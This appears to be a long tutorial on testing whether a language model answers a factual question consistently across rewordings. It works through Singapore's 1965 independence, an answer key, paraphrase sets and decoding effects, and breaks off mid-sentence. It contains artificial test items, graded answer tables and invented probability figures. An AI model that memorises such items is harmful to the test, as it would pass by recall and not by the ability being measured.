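# Testing whether a language model gives the same correct fact however the question is worded, with Singapore's independence in 1965 as the example

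## The test and the history behind its example

A paraphrase test checks whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives the same correct answer to a factual question whatever the wording. The tester chooses one fact, writes several questions that all ask for it, puts each question to the model in a fresh conversation and marks every reply right or wrong. Take the year in which Singapore became an independent country, which is 1965, and four ways of asking for it:

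- In what year did Singapore become an independent country?
- Singapore has been an independent country since what year?
- Name the year in which Singapore became an independent country.
- Singapore became an independent country. What year was that?

Suppose the replies are 1965, 1965, 1963 and 1965. The third is wrong, but a tester who had asked only the first question would have marked the model correct.

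To see how a harmless change of wording could matter at all, it helps to know how the reply comes about. A language model answers by continuing text. It receives the question as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the string and runs the calculation again, until the pick is a special token that ends the reply. For a question $q$ and a reply made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

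$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The question $q$ appears in every factor, so a new wording can change every probability. Suppose that when the year is due, the model gives 1965 a probability of 0.90 and 1963 a probability of 0.06 after one wording, but 0.46 and 0.49 after another (these figures are also invented). Software that always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, will print 1965 for the first question and 1963 for the second. Software that draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities may print either year for the second question, and will print 1963 about one time in seventeen even for the first. A single wrong reply can therefore come from the wording or from the random draw.

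Training on a very large body of text has adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the right year is usually the most likely continuation of a question like this. The model does not look up Singapore in a table of countries. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, but they generate that token by token too.

The test makes most sense closed-book, with no search engine, documents or other tools, so that the year has to come from the model's weights and the words of the question. Many chat products search the web when a question looks factual, and a model that reads 1965 off a web page has shown that it can find and copy a date, which is useful but different from recalling it.

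Consistency is agreement among the answers to equivalent wordings, and accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. The section on grading explains how to score agreement. A model that answers 1963 to all four questions is perfectly consistent but has an accuracy of zero. The model with one wrong answer in four is less consistent but far more accurate. When a question has only one correct answer, a model that is always right must also be consistent, but a consistent model may be repeating a mistake. A paraphrase test therefore needs an answer key from outside the model. The key for Singapore needs particular care because people used the word "independence" for three different years.

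### How Singapore became independent

Singapore was a British colony that gained its powers in stages. In 1958 the British parliament passed an act to make the colony a self-governing state. The new constitution gave the elected government control of all domestic affairs but withheld foreign affairs, external defence and internal security (National Library Board, 2019). The Governor proclaimed the change at one minute past midnight on 3 June 1959, according to a timeline in The Straits Times (2018). Although Britain still conducted Singapore's foreign policy, the first prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, was already calling out "Merdeka", the Malay word for independence, according to SG101's *Singapore as a Self-governing State* (2022), a page on a government education site. From 1960 to 1963 Singapore kept 3 June as its National Day.

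Lee's government wanted to complete the process by joining a larger country. On 9 July 1963 Britain, Malaya, Singapore, Sarawak and North Borneo signed an agreement to form the federation of Malaysia on 31 August. The start slipped to 16 September to give the United Nations time to finish a study of opinion in the two Borneo territories. On 31 August Lee proclaimed sovereignty in foreign affairs and defence anyway, before a crowd on the Padang, the field in front of City Hall, as Mothership's *Aug. 31 is M’sia’s National Day* (2019) recounts. Those were two of the powers Britain had retained in 1959.

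The effect of this declaration is doubtful. Lim Tin Seng's National Library Board article on the separation reports that neither the British nor the Malayan government sent representatives to the ceremony, and that both questioned whether the claim was legal or valid. The declaration is usually described as "de facto independence". A caption at the National Archives of Singapore (1963) links the shouts of "Merdeka" that day to independence "with the formation of Malaysia", which had not happened yet. Lim's article also dates the declaration to 9 July, the day of the Malaysia agreement. This must be a mistake, since the article's own note cites a speech of 31 August, and the archive's entry for Lee's *Text of Speech by the Prime Minister, Mr. Lee Kuan Yew* (1963) gives the same date. An answer key copied from a single reference article, even a library's, can contain this kind of error.

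Singapore became a state of Malaysia on 16 September 1963, and British sovereignty ended that day. The references disagree about this date too. Archontology's *Singapore*, a reference page that lists the country's successive constitutional forms, puts the end of British sovereignty at 31 August. The UK's *Malaysia Act 1963* (1963) is the better authority. Its first section gives no calendar date and says the Crown gives up sovereignty "on the day on which the new States are federated", so when federation was moved to 16 September, the end of British sovereignty moved too. Archontology's date appears to come from the original plan.

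Singapore had now left the British Empire without becoming a country of its own. In his proclamation that day, reproduced in the National Heritage Board's *Poster with the slogan 'Singapore goes gay for Malaysia Day'*, Lee declared that Singapore "shall forever be a part of the sovereign and independent state of Malaysia".

Singapore's union with Malaysia lasted less than 23 months. The ruling parties in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur contested each other's elections and quarrelled over taxes and the political standing of the Malays, and two communal riots broke out in Singapore in 1964. By June 1965 the Malaysian prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, had decided that Singapore must leave Malaysia. Ministers from both sides settled the terms in secret and signed the separation agreement after midnight on the night of 6 August, so it is dated 7 August. BiblioAsia's *The Days Leading to Separation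 in Lee Kuan Yew’s Own Words* (2026) prints a 1982 interview in which Lee recalls the wait for the typists, and the Singapore law minister, Eddie Barker, signing the agreement without reading it. Other Singapore ministers signed over the following two days, some of them very unwillingly.

The agreement took effect on Monday 9 August 1965. At 10 that morning Radio Singapore announced the proclamation of independence while the Tunku told the federal parliament. Parliament passed the necessary amendment by 126 votes to none, and royal assent followed by the end of the day. *Proclamation of the Republic of Singapore, Singapore, 9 August 1965* (Ting, 2019) gives the central passage. It first cites the Tunku's proclamation that Singapore would cease to be a state of Malaysia on that day. Lee then declares that Singapore "shall forever be a sovereign democratic and independent nation". He had used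 nearly the same sentence in 1963, including the closing hope for the welfare and happiness of her people in a more just and equal society. The two proclamations differ mainly in the status they declare for Singapore.

The United Nations admitted Singapore on 21 September 1965, though some accounts give the date as 20 September. The Security Council recommended admission on the 20th, by eleven votes to none according to the record of *Security Council resolution 213 (1965)* (UN Security Council, 1965). The next day the UN General Assembly (1965), "having received the recommendation", resolved to admit Singapore.

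The other event is the legal creation of the republic. According to the American reference series Country Studies, Singapore's Legislative Assembly passed an independence bill and a constitutional amendment on 22 December 1965. The amendment changed the name from State of Singapore to Republic of Singapore, and Archontology lists it as retroactive to 9 August. The companion law, Singapore Statutes Online's *Republic of Singapore Independence Act 1965* (1965), is also backdated. Under its opening section, it "shall be deemed to have come into operation" on 9 August, which it names Singapore Day. Singapore had therefore been independent for more than four months when its parliament enacted the title of republic. In law, Singapore became a republic on 9 August 1965, although the vote took place on 22 December, so a question about the year has the same answer by either date.

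### The answer key

The answer key for the question "In what year did Singapore become an independent country?" is 1965. The evidence is about as strong as it gets for a historical date. The proclamations of both governments give 9 August 1965, Singapore's statutes count from that day, and British law treats it as the day Singapore became a sovereign state separate from Malaysia. The key also has to specify how to treat replies that are neither the bare year nor nonsense.

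| Reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Correct | |
| 9 August 1965 | Correct | Adds a true day and month |
| British rule ended in 1963; Singapore became a separate country in 1965 | Correct | Keeps the two events apart and answers the question |
| 7 August 1965 | Correct year, wrong day | Date of the separation agreement; fails if the question asks for the full date |
| 1965, from Britain | Correct year, false addition | Singapore separated from Malaysia |
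| In the 1960s | Incomplete | True, but gives no year |
| When it left Malaysia | Incomplete | True, but gives no year |
| 1963 | Correct only under another reading | The August declaration, or the end of British rule |
| 1959 | Correct only under a loose reading | Internal self-government |
| 1957 | Wrong | Malaya's independence |
| 1942 | Wrong | The Japanese capture of Singapore |

The two replies that depend on another reading are still wrong answers to this question. A self-governing colony without its own foreign policy is not an independent country, and neither is a state within Malaysia. The hardest case is the sixteen days between the declaration of 31 August 1963 and the merger. Britain had not yet given up sovereignty, and the country that exists today dates itself from 1965, but someone could argue that Singapore was briefly independent then, as its prime minister told the crowd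 on the Padang. A careful tester will therefore mark 1963 wrong but record it separately from the other errors. If the question says "independent from Britain", 1963 becomes correct. That is a near-miss question, which looks like a paraphrase but has a different answer.

The separate record is worth keeping because the tester learns more from a reply of 1963 than from one of 1942, although both score zero. No reading of "independence" fits 1942, so that reply shows little more than that the model gave a famous date from the wrong part of Singapore's history. A reply of 1963 suggests that the model confused leaving British rule with becoming a separate country. To check, the tester can ask the same model what happened to Singapore in 1963 and in 1965. If it describes the merger and the separation correctly, it had the history available and attached the word "independence" to the wrong event.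 If it reports that Singapore left Malaysia in 1963, it has the wrong date for the separation. A reply of 1963 is also a reason to recheck the question, which may have been worded more loosely than intended.

Before attributing a wrong answer of 1963 to the events of that year, a tester needs to rule out an error in how the model generates numbers. Some models break numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1965 becomes "196" followed by "5", and 1963 differs only in the last token. An error at that token could produce 1963, but it should also produce 1964 and 1966. If the model is asked repeatedly and often answers 1963 but rarely 1964 or 1966, the events of 1963 are the more likely cause. Lee's two near-identical proclamations suggest how closely the texts about the two years resemble each other.

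### Singapore's independence as a test item

The year of Singapore's independence suits this test for several reasons. It is a four-digit number, so a program can find it in a reply without judging style or completeness. It also does not change, whereas a model that names a former prime minister of Singapore may only have old training data. Finally, a year is hard to guess by chance, unlike the answer to a yes-or-no question, although a model that knew only that many British colonies became independent in the 1960s would have far fewer years to choose from.

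The test asks for the year of independence, not the full date. Singapore's separation agreement, proclamation of independence, UN membership and republican constitution all date from 1965, so the correct answer is the same whichever of them counts as independence. However, a model that confuses independence with the UN vote also answers 1965 and passes. Asking for the day as well would catch that mistake, but it would require a stricter answer key and allow more partly correct replies.

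The main limitation of this example is that the fact is so well known. Singapore celebrates the date every year, and any short history of the country contains it. Capable models may well answer every fair wording correctly, and a test that they all pass cannot rank them or show at what point rewording starts to cause errors. How much a fact's popularity affects this is a question for the published experiments. One fact also cannot give a rate across facts, because each wording the tester adds is another observation of the same item. A tester who needs a harder item could ask for the day Singapore joined the United Nations. That date is firmly established but easy to confuse with the day before, and it presumably appears far less often in the text that models learn from.

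## Building a set of equivalent questions

A flawed list of questions can spoil the test as easily as a flawed answer key, and the damage is harder to notice afterwards. If one question differs slightly in meaning from the others, a model that interprets it correctly gives a different year, and the tester wrongly records an inconsistency.

### When two questions are the same

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes interrogative sentences from their content. A paraphrase set contains different sentences with the same content, so the tester needs a way to decide when two sentences have the same content.

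Formal semantics has a strict definition of equivalence, under which two questions are equivalent when each entails the other. In their lecture notes on the logic of questions, *Partitioning Logical Space*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990) say that $Q$ entails $R$ if, in every possible situation, a statement that truly answers $Q$ also truly answers $R$. For example, "Who walks in the garden?" entails "Does Mary walk in the garden?", because a complete list of the walkers settles whether Mary is one of them. The second question doesn't entail the first, because knowing whether Mary walks in the garden doesn't settle who else does.

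For a test that grades short replies this is nearly right, but not quite. Groenendijk and Stokhof compare "Who of John, Bill, and Mary will go to the party?" with the same question about who will not go. Whatever settles one settles the other, so the two are equivalent, yet the reply "John and Mary" names the guests in one case and the absentees in the other. Years allow the same trick. Anyone who knows the last full calendar year before Singapore became an independent country also knows the year of independence, and vice versa, but the correct reply is 1964. A paraphrase test therefore has to require that the short answers match as well. Write $a_Q(w)$ for the correct short answer to question $Q$ in a possible history $w$, and $W$ for the histories under consideration. Then $Q$ and $R$ are equivalent wordings if

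$$a_Q(w) = a_R(w) \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

The questions must have the same answer even if history had gone differently. "In what year did Singapore become independent?" and "In what year did Singapore leave Malaysia?" both have the answer 1965. But if Malaysia had never formed and Britain had given Singapore independence on its own in 1963, only the first question would have an answer.

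It is hard to decide how much to include in $W$. If it contains every logically possible history, hardly any paraphrase qualifies. "Singapore has been a sovereign state since which year?" and "In what year did Singapore become an independent country?" have different answers in a history where Singapore became independent in 1965, lost its independence and regained it in 1980, but nobody would reject the paraphrase for that reason. If $W$ contains only the actual history, every question with the answer 1965 becomes a paraphrase of every other, including a question about The Gambia. A workable rule is to hold fixed only what the original question takes for granted, which is roughly that Singapore became an independent country once and still is one, and to let the date and the route to independence vary. The "since" wording then passes and the question about leaving Malaysia fails. Deciding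 what the question takes for granted is still a judgement, but the tester can write it down before seeing any replies.

Linguists mostly work with something looser. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, use the term quasi-paraphrase for a rewording that keeps roughly the meaning of the original, and list 25 kinds of change that produce one. Some are harmless, such as turning an active verb into a passive one. Others change the facts. Under their heading of semantic implication, "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" counts as a quasi-paraphrase of "Google bought YouTube", and under change of tense "Pat loved Chris" goes with "Pat loves Chris". When Bhagat and Hovy asked two annotators to judge examples, the annotators accepted 70% of the pairs of each of these kinds, against 95% for ordinary synonyms. (The percentages are coarse, since they rest on ten pairs of each kind.)

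The changes most likely to damage a test of facts are those that Bhagat and Hovy label external knowledge. For example, "the government declared victory" and "Bush declared victory" match only for a reader who already knows who led the government. Replacing "became an independent country" with "left Malaysia" is the same kind of change. External knowledge changes made up 32% of the changes in one of the two paraphrase collections that Bhagat and Hovy sampled and 6% in the other, so the standard of equivalence in ready-made paraphrases depends on their source.

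*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) brought the looser notion into the testing of language models. Its collection, ParaRel, consists of sentences with a blank, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___". The paper calls a model consistent if its answers to quasi-paraphrases do not contradict each other. Of 100 pairs the researchers classified, 41 involved synonyms and only three relied on external knowledge. One of those three matches "[X] is represented by music label [Y]" with "[X], that is represented by [Y]", although [Y] in the second sentence could also be an agent or a lawyer.

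The missing words do little harm in ParaRel because Elazar and colleagues let the model choose only among the known answers for each relation, in this case record labels. A chatbot answering a typed question has no such list. Even restricting the replies to years would not fix a vague question about Singapore, because 1959, 1963 and 1965 would all still be allowed.

### Ways to vary the wording

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, gave a model four rules for rewording a question: use synonyms, change the forms of words, change the sentence structure, or change the conjunctions. These rules vary only vocabulary and syntax, as do most published question sets. The messages people type also differ in register, length, spelling and the chatter around the question.

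Changing the vocabulary is the riskiest way to reword this question, because many near-synonyms of "independent" can refer to something else in Singapore's history. "Sovereign state" is safe. "Self-governing state" changes the answer to 1959, and "state" alone is worse, since Singapore was also a state of Malaysia. "Republic" keeps the year but refers to a different event, because the republic was legally created by a separate act.

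Changing the syntax gives the tester more options, such as "since which year", a command that begins "Name the year", or a statement followed by a short question. Reversing the question to "Which country became independent in 1965?" doesn't work, because it has several right answers. Elazar and colleagues avoid the same problem by always putting the blank on the side of the relation that has only one correct answer.

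A change of register should alter only how the question sounds. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite questions in seven tones, among them formal, casual, polite and "supportive". It seems hard to ask for a date in a supportive tone without adding to the question, which may be why the prompt also forbids any change of meaning, intent or assumptions. Changing the length can also change the question, because a very short version can lose words that fixed the meaning and a writer may add extra facts to a long one.

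Chatter is the material around the question, such as a greeting or a reason for asking. The instructions to the judging model in *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a paper on generating paraphrases, rule out long or irrelevant text beyond the question. This keeps comparisons clean but removes a large part of how people write to chatbots. Chatter can stay if it carries no evidence about the answer. For example, "I am writing a quiz" is neutral, but "I am writing an essay on the end of the British Empire" points towards 1963.

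A question with a typing error is not strictly a paraphrase, but the writer still means the same thing, and a useful system should cope with it. The tester only has to make sure that the error does not produce a different word. For example, dropping two letters turns "Malaysia" into "Malaya", which became independent six years before Malaysia was formed.

### The Singapore questions

The set below has eight equivalent wordings and eight other questions that the tester asks in the same way but scores separately.

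| Question | Correct year | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did Singapore become an independent country? | 1965 | Equivalent | The base wording |
| Singapore has been a sovereign state since which year? | 1965 | Equivalent | New vocabulary and syntax |
| Which year marks the start of Singapore's existence as an independent country? | 1965 | Equivalent | New syntax |
| Kindly state the year in which Singapore attained the status of an independent country. | 1965 | Equivalent | Formal register |
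| so what year did singapore become its own country | 1965 | Equivalent | Casual register, no punctuation |
| singapore independence year? | 1965 | Equivalent, but the loosest of the eight | Very short |
| I am writing a quiz for my neighbours and want to check one answer. In what year did Singapore become an independent country? | 1965 | Equivalent | Chatter before the base wording |
| In waht year did Singapore becom an independant country? | 1965 | Equivalent | Typing errors in the base wording |
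| In what year did Singapore leave Malaysia? | 1965 | Related question | Same year, different fact |
| Singapore's National Day commemorates an event in which year? | 1965 | Related question | Depends on which event the country chose |
| In what year did British rule over Singapore end? | 1963 | Near miss | Sovereignty passed to Malaysia |
| In what year did Singapore become self-governing? | 1959 | Near miss | Domestic powers only |
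| In what year did Singapore join Malaysia? | 1963 | Near miss | The merger, not the separation |
| In what year did Malaya become an independent country? | 1957 | Control | A neighbour with a linked history |
| In what year did Jamaica become an independent country? | 1962 | Control | Another former British colony |
| In what year did The Gambia become an independent country? | 1965 | Control | Another country, same year |

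The wordings with chatter and with typing errors keep the rest of the base question word for word. If a model answers the base question correctly but repeatedly fails the misspelt one, the spelling is the most likely cause. The "sovereign state" wording changes both vocabulary and syntax, so either could explain a failure, and the tester would have to write another question to separate them. A set made only of bold rewordings would therefore produce many failures whose causes are hard to identify.

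The question "singapore independence year?" leaves out that Singapore became a country, so a strict reader could take it to include independence from Britain. It is still in the set because it resembles a column heading in a list of countries, where each country has one conventional year and Singapore's is 1965. A tester who disagrees should remove it before running the test, not after seeing a model fail it.

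A related question can have the same answer more or less by coincidence. The National Day question is about what Singapore celebrates, which has changed. In 1962, the correct answer would have been 1959, because the holiday then marked self-government.

Questions about connected facts are worth asking, but they don't count as paraphrases. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attaches an average of 7.84 "neighbour facts" to each fact it tests, including prerequisites, implications and looser associations, and keeps them separate from the target question. The near misses in the Singapore set only test whether the model has simply tied the word "Singapore" to 1965. The controls reuse the base wording with another country to detect a default guess.

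### Wordings to keep out

The table omits the most natural wording, "When did Singapore gain independence?", because it doesn't specify from whom or whether a year is precise enough. Singapore left Malaysia in 1965, but British sovereignty had ended in 1963. Most readers would probably answer 1965, and a model that does so should not be penalized. But a model that gives both dates and explains them has arguably written a better answer, and there is some justification for answering 1963, so a mismatch on this wording is very weak evidence that a model is unreliable.

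Leaving out the ambiguous wording makes the test less like real use, since that wording may well be the one people type most. It also removes some of the questions on which users get conflicting replies. A tester who cares about those users can run the ambiguous wordings as a separate list and count any reply that resolves the ambiguity as correct.

"In what year did Malaysia expel Singapore?" has a different defect. It presupposes an expulsion, and a bare "1965" accepts that claim. Official sources in Singapore describe the event differently. The government page *Singapore is out* (2015) states that Singapore "was expelled from Malaysia on 9 August 1965". A parliamentary answer from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) notes that historical accounts contain differing points of view, and cites Eddie Barker, the law minister who had signed the agreement,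 for the phrase "negotiated Separation". The year is the same in both accounts, but a model may respond with an objection to the word "expel", and the test would then measure how it handles a contested claim. The judging rules in *Hallucination-R1* would exclude this wording because they reject any paraphrase that adds a condition or a piece of information to the original.

The same rule excludes leaks, wordings that give the answer away. A crude leak states the year: "Singapore separated from Malaysia in August 1965. In what year did it become an independent country?" A subtler one lets the model find the year by subtraction: "Singapore marked fifty years of independence in 2015. In what year did it become independent?" A wording can also leak part of the answer, as "In which year of the 1960s" does by leaving only ten candidates. Ambiguity and false presuppositions tend to make a model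 look worse than it is, while leaks make it look better, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

A program can catch the most obvious questions that reveal the answer by flagging every question that contains a digit. A researcher can check the rest by replacing "Singapore" with "this country" and showing the question to someone who has not seen the original. If that person can work out the year, or narrow it down much, the wording reveals too much. "In what year did this country become an independent country?" passes because the reader can't answer it.

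### Sets for thousands of facts

A tester can review sixteen questions about Singapore individually. But to measure how often rewording changes answers in general, researchers need hundreds or thousands of facts, which produce too many questions to review this way. They either write question templates that fit many facts, or have a model write the wordings and then filter them.

ParaRel takes the first approach, with experts. Elazar and colleagues took one sentence pattern for each relation, such as a person's place of death, from an earlier benchmark. They added patterns from an automatically generated collection, keeping only those they judged correct. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both the subject and object of a known fact, and extracted more patterns by hand. After the annotators had written further patterns themselves, two additional experts reviewed and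 corrected the full set, discarding any pattern they could not agree on. ParaRel contains 328 patterns for 38 relations, with two to twenty for each.

To check the set, Elazar and colleagues filled 156 pairs of patterns with real names and asked graduate students in language processing whether the two sentences in each pair were paraphrases. They mixed in 61 pairs from different relations as controls. The students agreed with the expected label on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers asked the students to look again at any pair where they had disagreed with the label.

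The students also compared each pattern only with the original, whereas ParaRel's consistency score compares every pattern with every other. The score therefore uses many pairs that the students never judged. This wouldn't matter if the patterns were strictly equivalent, but two patterns that are each close in meaning to the original may not be close to each other.

Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, also wrote their wordings by hand, but as full questions. They distrusted automatic paraphrasing, citing a tool that had turned "Who is the composer of 'Perfect'?" into "Who is the vocalist of 'Perfect'?". They started from PopQA, a collection of 14,267 questions made by inserting names into fixed templates. For each of its 16 categories they wrote three to ten alternative templates,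 producing a set of 118,643 questions called PopQA-TP.

That number overstates the variety of the questions, because they all come from 117 templates, 16 original and 101 new. The quality of each template therefore affects many questions. One alternative to "What genre is Avatar: The Last Airbender?" is "What type of work is Avatar: The Last Airbender?", which could correctly be answered with "an animated television series" instead of a genre. The same template is used for all 1,619 subjects in the genre category. Some subjects also fit their templates badly even in the original PopQA, which asks for the religion of the Assumption of Mary, an event.

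Rabinovich and colleagues support the quality of the set by reporting an average similarity of 0.914 between each paraphrase and its original, where 1 means identical. A program calculates this by converting each question into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. But high similarity is weak evidence that two questions are equivalent. Two questions that differ only in using "composer" or "vocalist" would probably score well despite their different meanings, as would two that differ only in using "independent" or "self-governing".

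Faghih and colleagues automated nearly all of the work. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several rewordings of each question, which then went through three filters. The first removed near-copies by dividing the number of words shared with the original by the length of the shorter text and keeping only rewordings that scored below 0.8. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini checked whether the two questions had the same meaning, assumptions and answer. The third used a smaller model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, and required a score of 0.75 in both directions.

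The overlap filter only enforces variety, and the two later checks have to test whether the meaning is the same. The filter removes "What year did Singapore become independent?", a faithful and very common way of asking, because all six of its words occur in the base wording, an overlap of 6/6. "In what year did Singapore become a self-governing state?" changes the meaning but passes, because it shares only six of its nine words, an overlap of 0.67.

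Both of these have weak points. The entailment model learned mostly from statements, whereas questions, as Groenendijk and Stokhof point out, are neither true nor false. It is unclear what the model measures when it compares two questions, and it may be little more than general similarity. A tester could stay closer to the model's training data by comparing statements with a year filled in, such as "Singapore became an independent country in 1965" and "Singapore has been a sovereign state since 1965".

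GPT-4.1-mini both writes and judges the rewordings, so if it confuses two notions when it rewrites a question, it may confuse them again when it checks the result. Faghih and colleagues tested for this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by requiring a second model to agree. Agreement with human annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%, and their broad findings held. The stricter rule also reduced the average number of rewordings per problem from 8.44 to 7.30 with one second judge and to 4.37 with another.

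Five human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions from four benchmarks, deciding whether the two questions in each pair "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the automatic pipeline on 92.4% to 98.0% of the pairs. Agreement was 96.9% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions and the closest of the four to the Singapore case.

This is high for a single pair and less comfortable for a whole set. Suppose that the remaining 3.1% are all faulty paraphrases, and that faults occur independently. The chance that a set of eight rewordings contains at least one is then

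$$1 - 0.969^8 \approx 0.22.$$

More than a fifth of the sets would include a question that isn't equivalent to the others, and one such question is enough to make a model look inconsistent. The real share is probably lower, because faulty paraphrases tend to cluster in questions that are hard to reword. Still, a score that requires every answer in a set to be right is much more sensitive to them than an average is.

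The instructions also have a gap. Annotators had to decide whether the questions were interchangeable without changing the answer. "In what year did Singapore leave Malaysia?" passes that test, at least if the annotator doesn't imagine a different history. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) has the same gap. The researchers showed the correct answer to the model that wrote the paraphrases. Without it, the model had turned a question about a person's nationality into one about "ethnic background", and accuracy on the reworded questions fell from 37.0% to 27.4%, which the paper attributes to drifting meaning. When the model could see the answer, such errors disappeared, and the researchers saw no case in which the answer leaked into a question. But showing the answer only guards against paraphrases that change it. The question about leaving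 Malaysia would still get through, because its answer is also 1965.

### Typical wordings and the hardest wording

Every set so far is a sample of reasonable ways to ask the question, which lets a tester estimate how often a user's choice of words will matter. To find out whether any wording at all produces a wrong answer, a tester could instead search for the wording that the model handles worst, generating hundreds of candidates and keeping whichever one fails. Faghih and colleagues deliberately avoid such a search and describe their rewordings as natural and non-adversarial.

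The same model can get very different results depending on how the wordings are chosen. If the model fails on a fraction $p$ of all equivalent wordings, then $n$ wordings drawn at random include at least one failure with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 2%, a set of eight contains a failure about 15% of the time, and a search through 200 wordings finds one about 98% of the time. A tester could truthfully report either that the model nearly always passes or that it can nearly always be made to fail. The tester therefore has to state how the wordings were chosen, and to fix the list before looking at the replies, because dropping the easy questions afterwards turns a sample into a search for failures, even if nobody intended it.

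None of these sets comes from a record of what users typed, so calling them "typical" claims more than they can support. Faghih and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound on the instability that users would meet, because real messages vary more than filtered ones. That is plausible for typing errors, fragments and chatter, which their pipeline does not produce because its prompt asks for natural and fluent sentences. However, the overlap filter also removes the mildest rewordings, on which a model is presumably most stable, and any faulty paraphrase that slips through adds instability that is not real. Both effects raise the measured instability, so the lower bound is expected but not guaranteed.

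Faulty paraphrases are a worse problem in a search, because the search selects for them. If 3% of 1,000 candidates are faulty, and the model gives a non-matching answer to 80% of the faulty ones and 2% of the sound ones (invented figures again), the search returns about 24 faulty questions and 19 sound ones. More than half of the apparent failures are then faulty questions, which the model may have answered correctly. For Singapore, many of these would be about 1963. Before a model's hardest wording is reported, it should be reread to check that it still asks for the year in which Singapore became an independent country.

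## Asking, grading and scoring

After settling the list, the tester can send the eight equivalent wordings to a model. Only the wording should differ between requests, which takes some care because much of what affects a reply never appears on the screen.

### Asking the questions

Each question goes into a new conversation. If all eight went into one, the model's input would include its earlier answers, and a first reply of 1965 would make a second 1965 much more likely. The tester would get eight matching answers and learn almost nothing about the last seven wordings. Any memory feature that carries notes between chats has to be off for the same reason.

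Web search also has to be off, and leaving the search settings blank may not turn it off. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), which gave several commercial models the same request 200 times each, sent no search settings, but one of the models retrieves outside material by default.

The same study includes a good run record. It lists the model name that the researchers requested, the name returned with the replies, the address of the service, the date and the three minutes in which all the calls ran. It also notes that each call had a fresh context and a single message. The researchers sent no settings for randomness, and the providers don't disclose their defaults, so the record lists these as unknown. However, one model's requested and returned names were both "mistral-large-latest", which presumably refers to the newest version, so somebody repeating the run a year later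 could be testing a different model.

The record should include the system prompt, the text that a service's operator places before the user's message. In one experiment, Faghih and colleagues instructed models to say they don't know if a question is ambiguous or unanswerable. That instruction might make a cautious model decline to answer "singapore independence year?" but still answer the other seven wordings, even if it would otherwise give 1965 every time.

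The tester also has to state whether the model wrote out its working before answering. Some models don't allow full control over this. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists "adaptive" as the only reasoning mode for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so the amount of working can vary between requests, including between two wordings of the same question. Any limit on reply length also needs to be high enough for the model to finish its working and give the year. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, a follow-up to their first study of rewording, warn that a limit of 256 tokens on some mathematics answers may have inflated the disagreement between repeated runs.

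### Separating wording from chance

A lone 1963 among eight answers may be due to chance and not to the wording. The usual way to reduce that risk is greedy decoding, which is the limiting case of a setting called temperature. Write $z_i$ for the score that the model calculates for token $i$ before the software converts scores into probabilities. At temperature $T$, the software draws token $i$ with probability

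$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A lower temperature makes the top token more likely. In the invented example from the start, the model gave 1963 about one time in 17 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it gives 1963 about one time in 225, and the chance approaches zero as the temperature does. When the temperature is set to exactly zero, the software always picks the top token.

Hosted models' answers can still vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to how servers group requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the group affects that order. The same question can therefore produce slightly different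 token scores at busy and quiet times, which can change the top token if two are nearly tied.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the additions run in the same order every time, all 1,000 texts were the same.

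*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives 1965 a probability of 0.99 will therefore keep answering 1965, while one that gives 0.46 to 1965 and 0.49 to 1963 could switch between runs. Faghih and colleagues reran greedy decoding on 6,596 wordings of 902 mathematics problems, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the grades changed, depending on the model. Because each problem had about seven wordings, those changes altered the scores of 5.5% to 11.6% of the problems.

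Greedy decoding isn't always available. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), users of OpenAI's GPT-5 cannot set the temperature, and OpenRouter reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. With such models, the tester has to ask each wording more than once. Repetition is worth considering even where greedy decoding works, because a greedy answer shows only which year is most likely, not by how much.

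Suppose the tester asks the question ten times in each of the eight wordings and 70 of the 80 answers are right. That total could come from a model that answers 1965 with a probability of 0.875 whatever the wording, or from one that always answers 1965 to seven wordings and 1963 to the eighth. Asking each wording only once can't reliably tell these models apart, because the first model would still get exactly seven out of eight right about 39% of the time.

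The repeats do tell them apart. If $p_i$ is the probability of a correct answer to wording $i$, the variance of a single grade, scored 1 or 0, splits into two parts:

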